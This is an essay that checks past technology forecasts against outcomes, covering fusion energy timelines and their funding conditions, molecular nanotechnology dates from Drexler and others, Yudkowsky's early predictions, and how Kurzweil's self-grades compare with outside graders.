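In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (2023), Takeda, Keeley and Managi tested the old joke that fusion is thirty years away and always will be. They searched three databases for phrases such as "years away", followed up references, and collected 45 publications from 1986 to 2022. From each, they recorded the predicted number of years until fusion, using the midpoint of any range, and judged whether the prediction referred to a demonstration plant or a commercial one. They then fitted straight lines and curves to the numbers.

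One paper reports that the first fusion plant to feed the grid was predicted to be 19.3 years away thirty years before the paper was written, 28.3 years away twenty years before, 27.8 years away ten years before, and 17.8 years away at the time of writing. The paper concludes that the joke that fusion always stays the same number of years away is technically wrong, and that progress is accelerating.

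This looks less encouraging in calendar dates. Counting from 2023, the four figures point to about 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041. The expected date slipped by 19 years in the first decade and by 10 in the second, then stopped moving. Over the full thirty years, the expected wait shortened by a year and a half. It is good news that the date stopped receding, but "accelerating" is an odd way to describe that.

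In May 2026 Takeda told Gizmodo, for its article *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?*, that scientists "now" believe fusion is 17.8 years away. Taken literally, this moves the date to 2044. He was quoting his own paper and probably didn't mean to make a new forecast, but a date can easily slip this way without anyone deciding to change it.

The four figures are also poorly supported. They are points on a fitted curve, not averages of what scientists were saying at the time. Only one of the 23 remarks about a demonstration plant dates from before 2000. It is a 1989 statement, in the past tense, that fusion "was 10 or 20 years away". The curve passes almost exactly through it, so the figure of 19.3 years depends heavily on that one remark.

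The straight lines, which would show steady progress, are not statistically significant. Their p-values are 0.21 for demonstration plants and 0.17 for commercial ones, so data with no real trend would give slopes at least this steep about one time in five or six. Only the curves meet the usual threshold for significance. The text is also inconsistent about which slope belongs to which milestone. In the table of results, the wait falls by 2.5 years per decade for demonstration plants and 4.3 for commercial ones.

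A bigger problem is that about a dozen of the entries counted as forecasts just repeat or mention the joke. Takeda and colleagues argue that anyone who quotes the number probably shares the sentiment, but this is hard to accept in some cases. They count a book written "to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away" as a forecast of 50 years, and one of Takeda's own earlier publications, which mentions the "longstanding quip", as a forecast of 30.

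Eleven of the 26 remarks about commercial plants repeat the joke that fusion is always decades away. From 1996 to 2011 the joke puts fusion about 50 years away, in 2014 and 2015 about 40, and from 2018 about 30. Part of the apparent progress towards a commercial plant may therefore be a change in how people tell the joke.

Several other entries give only a minimum, such as "at least 25 years away", which the researchers treat as a best guess. Another, from 2021, reports that a company's machine would start operating in 2025 and that reactors would be on sale in the early 2030s, yet the data list it as 19 years. The review is weak evidence of what fusion scientists expected. The official dates are better evidence because someone took responsibility for each one and specified its milestone.

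### Were the dates conditional on funding?

The usual defence of the missed dates is that fusion scientists promised a plant only if someone paid for it, and nobody did. In Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022), an anonymous plasma physicist writes that planners in the 1970s said fusion would take 15 to 30 years, depending on the budget. They also described a low level of funding that the physicist calls "fusion never", and the physicist says actual funding has been even lower.

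This condition was in the original documents. Post wrote in 1971 that his timetable needed five good years of physics, and that research could not live on "a static or declining budget". Simon, by contrast, complained that too few people had worked on computer chess only after his deadline had passed.

The planners of 1976 were more exact. ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) came from the Energy Research and Development Administration, which then ran the American programme. Since other people would decide the funding, the planners described five levels of effort and gave each its own outcome:

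- With research at an arbitrary level, a practical power system "might never be built".
- With moderately growing funds, a demonstration plant might operate early in the 21st century.
- With ample but limited funds, the aim was the late 1990s.
- With an accelerated programme, it was the early to middle 1990s.
- With as much money as the programme could usefully spend, it was around 1990.

The planners worked out the middle case in detail, with a plant in 1998 at a total cost of $15.5 billion. They estimated that a slower schedule, with a plant in 2005, would cost $16.2 billion because the laboratories would have to run for longer. The table compares the middle case with the funding the programme received, using Rowberg's figures converted to 1978 dollars.

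| Fiscal year | Planned for a plant in 1998 ($ million) | Received ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 410 | 325 |
| 1983 | 715 | 314 |
| 1988 | 879 | 190 |
| 1995 | 1,041 | 168 |
| 1978–98 in total | 15,514 | About 4,500 |

The programme got less than a third of the money, and the gap was widest in the years when the planners expected to be building the plant.

The U.S. Congress' *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* (1980) set a goal of having a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. Congress found that a lack of money, rather than technical barriers, was holding back progress, and that going faster would require raising the budget by 25% in both 1982 and 1983 and doubling it within seven years. According to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980), the Department of Energy had opposed an earlier version of the bill as too ambitious.

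Congress did not meet the condition it had set. *Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the 1983 budget was 24% below what the Act called for. The Department of Energy had already dropped its plans for the demonstration plant and the large test device that was supposed to come before it, citing the shortage of money.

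The Fusion Policy Advisory Committee's *Final Report* (1990) recommended a demonstration plant by 2025 and a commercial one by 2040. The committee's covering letter warned that without the first funding increases for new facilities, fusion would remain a research effort "without reasonably-timed energy objectives". Dean recalls in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) that the committee assumed a budget of $620 million by 1996, but Congress provided $244 million.

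These forecasts pass the test for an honest condition. If a plant had opened in 1998 on the budget that the programme actually received, the planners of 1976 could not have taken the credit, because they had tied that date to a budget more than three times as large. Since that condition was not met, their dates for a plant don't count as failed predictions. This defence doesn't cover Rose, who attached no condition to his forecast in the passage that Temming reprints. It also doesn't show whether the planners would have been right if the money had come.

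### Would the money have been enough?

Stephen Dean, who chaired the planning group in 1976, argues that magnetic fusion would probably have reached ignition, the point at which the plasma keeps itself hot, by 2004 if the government had built a compact tokamak proposed for the early 1990s. He is defending his own plan, but he is right that the United States built no major new machine as a step toward a power plant after the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton.

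However, some of the forecasts had their money and still failed. Between 1971 and 1977 the American budget for magnetic fusion rose more than sixfold after inflation, and it stayed near that level until 1984. A strict reader could say that the budget became "static" after 1977, but the five years that Post had called critical were over by then. No applications of fusion power followed in the 1980s. Similarly, the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress in 1971 that it could show fusion to be scientifically feasible by 1980, given adequate funding. Rowberg reports that Congress responded by giving the programme more than it had asked for. (The commission didn't say how much would be adequate, so its defenders can always say that it needed more.)

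The Princeton machine is a fairer test, because the government did build it. In April 1983 GAO reported that the Department of Energy hoped to reach breakeven there in 1986, the point at which the plasma produces as much fusion power as is used to heat it. The department already knew about the first budget cuts when it gave that date. The machine closed in 1997 without reaching breakeven. Dean writes that the three largest tokamaks had reached conditions "approximating" breakeven. That description is generous, because breakeven is a ratio of fusion power to heating power of 1, and the best ratio any tokamak using deuterium and tritium had reached by 2000 was about 0.6.

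Laser fusion was better funded because the military uses the same experiments for weapons research. In 1990 the advisory committee proposed an upgraded laser that would demonstrate ignition before 2000. In 2004 Dean said the National Ignition Facility aimed to achieve ignition around 2010. It did so in December 2022, about twelve years after that target.

Even the 1976 planners expected the date to depend on results as well as money. In their middle case, which assumed ample funding, good results would have brought the first tokamak plant forward to 1995 and poor ones would have delayed it until 2005. By 2000 Japan and the European Union were both spending considerably more on fusion than the United States, but neither had a plant.

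The shortage of money was also partly a result of the delays. In the early 1980s officials began telling Congress that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years off. Rowberg thinks this was a turning point, after which Congress stopped mentioning target dates, pushed the programme towards basic science and began to cut its budget. The end of the energy crisis and general pressure on federal spending also contributed to the cuts. But blaming the delay on the cuts leaves unexplained why legislators who had voted for a plant by 2000 lost patience.

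A shortage of money probably explains much of the delay, especially the lack of any large new American machine for magnetic fusion. But the record of the machines governments did fund suggests that even a fully funded programme would have missed 1998, though nobody can say by how much.

Experts still disagree about the main obstacle. Among those who answered Gizmodo in 2026, Carlos Romero Talamás, the founder of a fusion company, blamed inadequate funding. Arianna Gleason of the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory cited the need for materials that can survive years of heat and radiation. Takeda thought the hardest part was making all of a plant's systems work together. Holdren points out that fusion plants will have to breed their own tritium, and that neutrons may weaken parts of the reactor so quickly that replacing them makes the plant uneconomic. More money would help with these problems,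 but researchers can't predict how long they would take to solve.

### ITER and the private companies

ITER, a very large tokamak under construction in southern France, shows what can happen after governments commit to paying. Its members include the European Union, the United States, Russia, Japan, China, South Korea and India. Its designers want the plasma to produce ten times the power that heats it, but the machine will not generate electricity. The partners were supposed to decide in 1998 whether to build it, but they postponed the decision.

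In 2022 the Astral Codex Ten reviewer wrote that ITER had largely kept to its schedule since a reorganisation in 2014, with first experiments due in 2025 and full operation in 2035. In 2024 ITER's managers acknowledged a delay and moved the start of research to 2034 and the first use of deuterium and tritium to 2039. They blamed the pandemic and faults in large components, among other things. ITER's members had been paying for the project throughout.

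The reviewer's own forecasts are worth following because they include probabilities and a resolution criterion. The reviewer counts fusion as achieved when a project produces at least five times the energy put into the fuel, either continuously or in shots a second apart, or sells fusion power commercially. The reviewer gave ITER a 50% chance of achieving this by 2035, but the new schedule has almost ruled that out. The reviewer also gave an 80% chance that somebody would succeed by 2035, and that forecast is still open.

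Private companies have set much earlier dates:

- Lockheed Martin announced in 2014 that it would have a prototype of a truck-sized reactor within five years. In 2022 the reviewer noted that the company had yet to publish evidence of even a fully ionised plasma. This looks like silent abandonment, although the company may just be secretive.
- Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which came out of MIT in 2018, aimed to get fusion within ten years and planned to finish its tokamak, SPARC, in 2025. It missed that date and moved the start of operation to 2027. The reviewer had given SPARC only a 30% chance of success by 2025, which earns a good Brier score of 0.09.
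- General Fusion, a Canadian company, is the one that Takeda and colleagues recorded as 19 years away. Its demonstration machine, planned for Culham in England, did not start in 2025.
- Helion, an American company, said in 2021 that its next machine would produce more electricity than it used in 2024. In May 2026 Romero Talamás still expected the field to need up to ten more years for this.

These companies have a reason to give early dates, since they are raising money from investors who want a return within their lifetimes. But a shortage of funds is becoming a weaker excuse for delays. More than 50 private fusion companies now exist, and private capital is the largest source of funding in Western countries. The US federal fusion science programme had $790 million in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy*. Even so, Tammy Ma, who directs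 a fusion institute at the laboratory that runs the National Ignition Facility, told Gizmodo in 2026 that no other facility had come close to matching NIF's energy gain.

In a 2016 article included in Takeda and colleagues' review, H. Hornfeld wrote that commercial fusion electricity was "probably still 10 years away", a forecast that has just expired.

Holdren has long been more cautious. In 1989 a committee he chaired wrote that large-scale commercial use of magnetic fusion would come in 2015 at the earliest, and probably in 2030 or later. In 1995 a presidential panel he led found commercial plants by about 2040 a reasonable goal if the money was available, according to the American Institute of Physics. He now says he would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050. His dates have moved later each time, but none has been proved wrong. His recent note mentions his work on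 both reviews but not the dates they gave.

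## What became of the dates set for molecular nanotechnology?

A handful of enthusiasts and small non-profit groups set the dates for molecular nanotechnology, and hardly anyone remarked when those dates passed. The field never had a programme like the one planned for fusion in 1976, whose planners could blame Congress for not funding it.

### What would an assembler do?

Molecular nanotechnology is mostly the idea of the engineer Eric Drexler, who described it in a 1981 technical paper and a popular 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*. Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them bump into each other. Drexler imagined a machine called an assembler, smaller than most living cells, that would hold a reactive molecule in a mechanical arm and push it against the workpiece at a chosen spot, where it would bond. Billions of assemblers, each repeating this step millions of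 times a second, could build large objects to an exact atomic plan, as well as more assemblers. Reason's *It's a Small, Small World* describes an idea from Drexler's student days, a "meat machine" the size of a microwave oven that would turn grass clippings or old bicycle tyres into fresh beef in two hours.

Nobody could build an assembler directly, so Drexler proposed to start from biology, because cells already contain molecular machines made of protein. Engineers would redesign proteins to make crude machines, use those to make better ones from stiffer materials, and continue through several generations of machines.

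The goal later changed from swarms of free-moving assemblers to a desktop factory. Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to promote the technology, and the institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* explains that he and others came to think the swarms inefficient. His warning that runaway copies of assemblers could destroy the biosphere (the "grey goo" problem) had also put scientists off. In the new design, called molecular manufacturing, fixed rows of tiny machines would join molecules into parts, and larger machines would join the parts into products. Drexler has estimated that such a factory, about a metre across, could make the parts for another in roughly 1,000 seconds.

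Most of what people now call nanotechnology is not molecular nanotechnology. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). A carbon nanotube fits this definition, even though it can't build anything. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a review published by the charity evaluator GiveWell in June 2015, therefore treats atomically precise manufacturing separately from nanotechnology in this broader sense.

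### The dates

On 26 June 1992 Drexler testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore. Gore asked what advances he would expect by 2010 if molecular nanotechnology got the kind of support biotechnology had received over the previous ten years. Drexler replied that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave but not how fast a research programme would progress. He then gave his usual answer, that "15 years would not be surprising for major, large-scale applications".

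Drexler's figure pointed to 2007, when there were no assemblers and no applications of them. But it is hard to say how badly he missed. People say something "would not be surprising" even when they think it only 20% likely, and a failed 20% forecast has a Brier score of just 0.04, where 0 is perfect. Gore's question had also assumed a budget like biotechnology's. But Drexler introduced the figure with "I commonly answer", so he was evidently giving it to people who hadn't mentioned that condition.

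The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix ran to warn about the technology's dangers, made bolder predictions. It originally claimed that molecular manufacturing "might" arrive by 2010, "likely" would by 2015, and "almost certainly" would by 2020. The 2010 claim was too weak to be proved wrong, but the 2020 claim was wrong, and its Brier score is about 0.90 if "almost certainly" meant 95%. Phoenix was a little more careful in August 2003, when he wrote that there was "very little doubt" the technology would arrive within three decades, and perhaps within ten years, according to Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003). The centre's near-certain date was therefore 2020 or 2033, depending on the statement.

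The most detailed dates are in Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Productive Nanosystems* (2007), a roadmap that Drexler helped to lead and edit after workshops at American national laboratories. It gave each stage a range of years:

| Stage | Typical product | Years ahead | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next generation | DNA or protein frameworks holding varied components, about 10 million atoms | 2–10 | 2009–2017 |
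| Level 1 | Robust polymer-based systems, about 100 million atoms | 5–15 | 2012–2022 |
| Level 2 | Robust systems in varied engineering materials, about a billion atoms | 10–25 | 2017–2032 |
| Level 3 | Systems as complex as the large manufactured products of 2007 | 15–30 | 2022–2037 |

The first stage has held up best, because researchers now fold and assemble DNA into structures of about this size. Level 1 was to use artificial machines that build polymers, as the ribosome does in a cell, and to yield about a gram per laboratory run. Nobody could do this in 2022. The two later stages are still open, though each depends on the ones before it. The roadmap also warned that the lack of concrete designs limited what anyone could conclude about development times, so its table looks more exact than its text.

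Conventional researchers set dates too. Scientific American's *Nanotechnology's Future* predicted work on systems of nanostructures from about 2010 and on "molecular nanosystems" after 2015 to 2020. In 2000 government planners estimated that products using nanotechnology, in the broad sense, would be worth $1 trillion a year worldwide by 2015. Figures from the National Nanotechnology Initiative put the market at about $30 billion in 2000 and $300 billion in 2010. At the same 25% annual growth, it would have reached about $900 billion by 2015, close to the estimate. But the size of the market depends on how much of a product's price economists count when only one ingredient is nanoscale.

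### How the word changed its meaning

A forecaster who had promised "nanotechnology by 2007" could have pointed to that market and claimed success. Drexler and Foresight refused. As early as November 1987, when a British trade journal used "nanotechnology" for any manufacturing at scales of 0.1 to 100 nanometres, Foresight was defending the narrower meaning. Years later, in *the nanotechnology we were promised*, Foresight Institute still insisted that the word ought to mean building working machines at the nanometre scale, just as "microtechnology" does at a larger one. According to Foresight Institute's *A bird’s-eye view of half a century of nanotechnology*, Drexler argues that very few current nanotechnologies are even on the path to his goal.

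Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering a spherical molecule of carbon, did the most to separate the two meanings. He had at first supported Drexler. In 1993 he called himself a fan and gave copies of Drexler's books to Rice's governors. By 1997 he had doubts. In *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, Pescovitz asked him when the technology would take off, and he said there was "no sensible way of telling right now".

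Smalley also described two problems, "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". An assembler's fingers must be made of atoms, so they would be too thick to work among atoms, and the atom they were holding would stick to them. Placing an atom also disturbs its neighbours. Smalley reckoned that up to 20 atoms take part in a typical reaction and that each can move in three directions, so a machine would have to control up to 60 movements at once. He conceded a good deal by adding that an enzyme or other catalyst at the fingertip might manage this.

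Smalley repeated the objections in Scientific American in 2001 and debated them with Drexler in Chemical & Engineering News in 2003. According to the magazine's introduction to the exchange, *Drexler Smalley Debate*, he also worried by then that talk of the technology's dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology as a whole. The National Nanotechnology Initiative was only a few years old, and its supporters had a reason to keep grey goo out of the discussion. Drexler has argued that this fear helped to push his version of nanotechnology out of the programme.

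The exchange didn't settle whether assemblers are possible. Drexler replied that he had never claimed they could build everything, and that Smalley was attacking a machine nobody had proposed. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham who manipulates single atoms, doubts much of Drexler's programme but thinks Smalley misunderstood key parts of it. Richard Jones, a physicist at Sheffield and another sceptic, wrote that Smalley hadn't delivered the "killer blow" that critics were hoping for. But Smalley's side won the argument over what "nanotechnology" meant, and got the funding.

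### Did anyone say that the dates had passed?

The nearest thing to an acknowledgement came early, in *CRN at Five Years Old* (Treder, 2008), which reviewed the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's original claims and quoted its old dates next to its new ones. Under the new dates, the technology "might" arrive by 2010 to 2015, "more plausibly" would by 2015 to 2020, and "almost certainly" would by 2020 to 2025. Treder said openly that the time frame had moved about five years later. The centre was then five years old, so its expected wait was about as long as when it began.

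Treder deserves credit for doing this before any of the dates had expired, and for printing the old figures where readers could compare them. But Treder was less candid in changing "likely" to "more plausibly" without saying so, and in presenting the delay as part of a welcome convergence with mainstream scientists, who had supposedly moved from "never" to "perhaps around 2030 or so". The end of 2025 has now passed too, and nobody has built a nanofactory.

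Foresight's response was vaguer. By 2005 it recognised that the lack of a clear path from existing science was a major problem, which is why it helped to commission the roadmap. In 2010 its president, J. Storrs Hall, wrote of the 1989 vision that the reality was "shaping up differently from the neat visions of those times", though he insisted that it was taking shape. He admitted that something had gone wrong but didn't say what, or how many years off the forecasts were. Foresight's account of its history mentions neither the fifteen-year estimate Drexler gave the Senate nor any other date for the technology's arrival. It does mention a $250,000 prize, established in 1996, for building a nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale computing device to a fixed specification. That specification is a better resolution criterion than any the forecasters used, and the prize was still unclaimed in 2017.

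Drexler changed the name and stopped giving dates. His book *Radical Abundance* (2013) calls the goal "atomically precise manufacturing". In a first look at the book, *The Once & Future Nano King* (2013), the historian McCray found the attempt to separate the new term from the old one fascinating, but thought the core idea still went back to building things atom by atom. In January 2014 Drexler told an audience in Oxford that policymakers shouldn't count on the technology to fix climate change, because "the time required to get from here to these technologies is unknown" (Oxford Martin School, *Don’t count on nanotechnology to find the ‘fix’ for C02 emissions*, 2014).

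This is sensible advice, and close to what he had told Gore before offering a number. But nine months later he told GiveWell that it would be "hard to rule out" success within ten years of setting up a well-funded and well-run programme. That forecast can't expire, because the ten years begin only when someone provides the money, and even then failure wouldn't contradict a claim that success was hard to rule out.

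The economist Robin Hanson, an outsider who admires Drexler's engineering and calls him a hero, gave the bluntest assessment. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, Hanson (2013) guessed that the world had come 10 to 30% of the way to full nanotechnology in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, with no sign of acceleration, and concluded that one to three centuries remained. (His percentages give 63 to 243 years, so he rounded up.) He asked for better guesses, but his at least compared the progress made with the time it had taken.

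### Was the idea unsound, or did nobody pay for it?

Drexler says progress was slow because scientists never agreed the goal was feasible, so nobody organised an effort to reach it. It is true that nobody organised one. Britain's Royal Society wrote in 2004 that it knew of no funding agencies supporting research on such machines. GiveWell found in 2015 that the American nanotechnology budget of more than $1.5 billion a year included no focused effort towards atomically precise manufacturing. Jones thought that $150 million over ten years, about 1% of that budget, would make the field grow significantly.

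Jones doesn't think money was the main problem, however. He points to the large amount of nanoscience that bears directly on Drexler's proposals, even though none of it was done for Drexler. It has shown that, unlike in an ordinary factory, surfaces at the nanoscale stick together strongly and the constant jostling of molecules shakes any small part out of position. He also recalls that Don Eigler's work on moving single atoms attracted investors, who drifted away when the advances they had hoped for didn't come. Jones says he can't rule out getting from soft, wet machines made of protein or DNA to the hard, dry ones in Drexler's designs, but that no one knows how to do it.

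None of this shows that the idea is unsound. The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed it in 2006 at the request of Congress and did not identify specific flaws in Drexler's calculations. It concluded that nobody could yet predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of such a system, and recommended funding experiments. Molecular machines in living cells already build complicated things, but that doesn't prove a machine could make products such as laptops out of diamond.

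A technology can be possible and still be two hundred years away. Drexler uses a method he calls exploratory engineering to work out what known physics would allow. As Hanson points out, the method is little help in predicting how soon a technology will be built. Drexler knew this in 1992, and his estimate of fifteen years was not based on any calculation.

Drexler's own earlier case also weakens the funding defence. According to Reason's summary, he argued that the revolution could hardly be avoided because many separate routes led to assemblers, every step would bring its own rewards, and researchers didn't need to believe in the final goal to keep going. If he had been right, the technology wouldn't have needed a dedicated programme. Researchers did take many of those steps and were rewarded for them (Fraser Stoddart, who won a Foresight prize in 2007, shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry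 for molecular machines), but the steps didn't produce an assembler.

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology can't defend its forecast by pointing to a lack of funding. It said that molecular manufacturing almost certainly "will" exist by 2020, which implies that somebody will pay for it. Drexler has a better claim to this defence, because the funding condition was in Gore's question. Yet if a nanofactory had appeared in 2007 on a very small budget, he probably wouldn't have told the Senate that his forecast didn't count.

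Sceptics made dated forecasts too, and at least one has come due and proved right. In August 2014 Adam Marblestone, a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who thinks some form of the technology is possible in the long term, told GiveWell that its distinctive dangers were "extremely unlikely" to arise within ten years.

The lack of money and the difficulty of the science help explain why the machines don't exist, but not why so few people commented when the dates passed. One reason is probably that few people still cared. In 2013 the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, one of the three organisations GiveWell listed in the field, had revenue of $2,194. Foresight was much better off, but by 2017 its workshops covered blockchains and artificial intelligence as well as atomic-scale technology.

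### Yudkowsky's early dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, now among the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, argued in an essay he last updated in 1999, when he was about twenty, that nanotechnology was coming soon and that someone would almost certainly misuse it, perhaps destroying the planet. He noted that a graph of the smallest things people could manipulate reached the atomic scale in about 2035, but he set that date aside because of recent advances in moving atoms. He reported that Drexler was "now giving the ballpark figure of 2013" and put his own guess at "no later than 2010".

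His remedy was to build a superhuman AI first. In 2001 the Singularity Institute, which he had helped found for this purpose, estimated that its AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Neither nanofactories nor superhuman AI existed by 2010, and there was still no superhuman AI when the estimate's full range ended in 2020.

Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, brought these dates back into discussion. Yudkowsky had begun to say that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel, a researcher who puts the risk at a single-digit percentage, wanted readers to look at Yudkowsky's record before adopting his confidence. Yudkowsky's old view of nanotechnology and his new view of AI were both predictions of near-term doom from an emerging technology, and both were far outside the consensus. Garfinkel's main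 complaint was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken the failed predictions into account. When Yudkowsky wrote about his early mistakes, he mostly discussed why he had taken so long to see that AI was dangerous.

Yudkowsky had disowned the early work. On his website, he tells readers to regard anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'", whose opinions he says he doesn't share. Commenters who defended him thought it absurd to hold a public figure to what he wrote at twenty. One also quoted the caveat that followed the institute's dates, which Garfinkel had left out: "this is only a guess, and heavily contingent on funding levels".

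That sentence puts the condition in the original text, as the fusion planners did in theirs, and makes the forecast less confident than it looks in Garfinkel's quotation. The same defender thought the fifteen-year range read like a 70% interval, and a 70% forecast that fails scores 0.49, which is poor but not disgraceful. Age is a weaker excuse for this estimate than for the essay, because an organisation published the estimate as a statement of its plans.

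Yudkowsky has also come closer to an acknowledgement than Garfinkel allowed. In a later imaginary dialogue, he describes "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 expected AI to take off in 2020 and a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He says this futurist was "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed". (If 2020 was his estimate in 1999, the institute's most likely date in 2001 was at least ten years sooner.) He then excuses the lack of probabilities by saying that almost nobody attached them to forecasts in 1999. That is a weak excuse, since I. J. Good was giving odds and error ranges for thinking machines in 1959.

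Yudkowsky's blanket disavowal means that nobody can fairly quote his 1999 essay as his current opinion, and disowning it in public is better than the silence that met most of the dates in this field. But, as one commenter replied to his defenders, it doesn't remove a failed prediction from the record. It also rejects everything he wrote before a certain year, good and bad, so a reader can't tell which mistake he thinks he made. He might have trusted popular accounts of laboratory results too readily, or assumed that anything he could picture clearly must be near. He could still have either habit after changing his opinion, and a reader deciding how far to trust his present confidence would want to know whether he does.

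Even so, the two misses are weak evidence by themselves. Garfinkel said he had deliberately picked unflattering examples, so they don't give a failure rate, and Yudkowsky made both forecasts within the same few years as a young man. A series of later forecasts with dates and probabilities would be better evidence, but Yudkowsky has since written that he considers naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity".

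## How do public forecasters grade themselves, and do others agree?

Yudkowsky disowned his early forecasts all at once. Other forecasters publish a grade for each of theirs, which should tell readers more, though the grades depend a lot on who assigns them. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who forecasts by extending exponential trends in computing, gave himself 86% for a set of predictions that two groups of outside graders scored at 42% and 30%.

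### Kurzweil's 86%

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described what life would be like in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Once the first of those years was over, Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions for 2009 and graded them like this:

| His grade | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 115 | 78% |
| Essentially correct | 12 | 8% |
| Partially correct | 17 | 12% |
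| Wrong | 3 | 2% |

Kurzweil added the first two rows together to get 127, or 86%. The number of predictions depends on how one divides the sentences, and he had also counted them differently. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he found 108 predictions in the same book, 89 of them entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, together 94%.

Kurzweil uses "essentially correct" for predictions that he expected to come true within a year or two of the deadline. He defends the category by saying that the book gave its dates in decades, and that his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries, not by a few years. As an example, he cites a $20,000 bet he made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test (pass for a person in conversation) by 2029. In a film Kurzweil was making, a computer character fails the test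 in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He concedes that Kapor would win the money in that case, but says that his own vision of the future would still be "essentially correct".

That is a reasonable way to compare Kurzweil with Kapor, but a poor way to grade ten-year forecasts about portable computers and wireless networks, because few people in 1999 thought those would take centuries. The useful part of such a forecast is the year. Kurzweil makes this point in the same essay, where he says he took up forecasting to decide when to launch his inventions, because he had noticed that most inventors fail when "their timing is wrong".

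One of Kurzweil's 147 predictions shows how the middle grades affect the total. Number 5 was that people would typically have "at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", linked in a network. To defend it, Kurzweil imagines someone sitting at a computer and a printer, with a phone, a camera, a music player or a headset in their pockets. That is about half a dozen devices. He gets "close to a dozen" by noting that many of them contain more than one computer, and adds that multi-core chips will soon take the number past twelve. He graded the prediction essentially correct, so it counts towards the 86%.

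Kurzweil's prediction number 14 for 2009 was that people would create most text by dictating to a computer, that keyboards would still be in use, and that the software would be far more accurate than human transcriptionists. He admits that most text in 2009 wasn't dictated, but cites a dictation app that became popular on the iPhone in December of that year. He graded the prediction partially correct, so it is neither part of the 86% he counts as correct nor one of his three wrong predictions.

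On these two predictions, he scores zero out of two if only "correct" counts, one by his own rule, and two if a partial success counts in full. Across all 147, he scores 78% under the strict rule and 92% under his own rule with half a point for each partial success. Prediction 14 contains three claims, and only the claim that people would still use keyboards was clearly true in 2009.

The predictions he marked as simply correct need checking too. One was that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". Part of his evidence is a range of jackets, vests and trousers with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. Another was that most portable computers would have no keyboard, which he supports by counting music players and cameras as portable computers. He has an argument for this, since the full prediction was about devices that make phone calls and give directions, and a smartphone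 does both. (A camera does neither.)

Some of his predictions were clearly good. In an earlier book, written in the 1980s, he expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997.

### The same book, graded by outsiders

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, wasn't satisfied with any of the existing scores. He first chose ten of the predictions at random and graded them himself. He judged five more or less true and four more or less false, and couldn't classify one. He then looked for volunteers, and reported the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013).

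He divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked the volunteers to mark each one as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. The instructions, which are in a companion post to *Assessing Kurzweil*, gave Kurzweil two extra years, so anything that had happened by 2011 counted, and trivial predictions earned full marks. But the volunteers were not to give him the benefit of the doubt when a statement was ambiguous. They had to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood by it, and whether believing it then would have let that reader make a profit.

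Eighteen people volunteered to grade Kurzweil's 172 statements, and nine did so. They made 531 assessments, and one of them graded every statement. They marked 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering site called Youtopia, made 204 assessments and marked 30% true and 57% false. Counting all the undecided answers from the nine volunteers as true would raise Kurzweil's score to only 54%. Armstrong called him "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

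The outside grading also has weaknesses. Armstrong recruited volunteers on Less Wrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, and on a futurology forum, and they knew whose predictions they were grading. One reader suggested that some of their "false" marks might be wrong because they hadn't heard of the latest products. Splitting predictions into separate statements can distort the score too. Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One grader marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got credit for predicting that local roads would mostly stay the same. When several statements depend on one mistaken idea, splitting them counts a single error four or five times.

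These problems could explain a gap of ten points, perhaps twenty, but hardly one of more than forty. Some of the gap must come from how Kurzweil reads his own predictions. He knows what he meant in 1999 and counts a prediction as correct when something similar has happened, while other graders have only the words he wrote.

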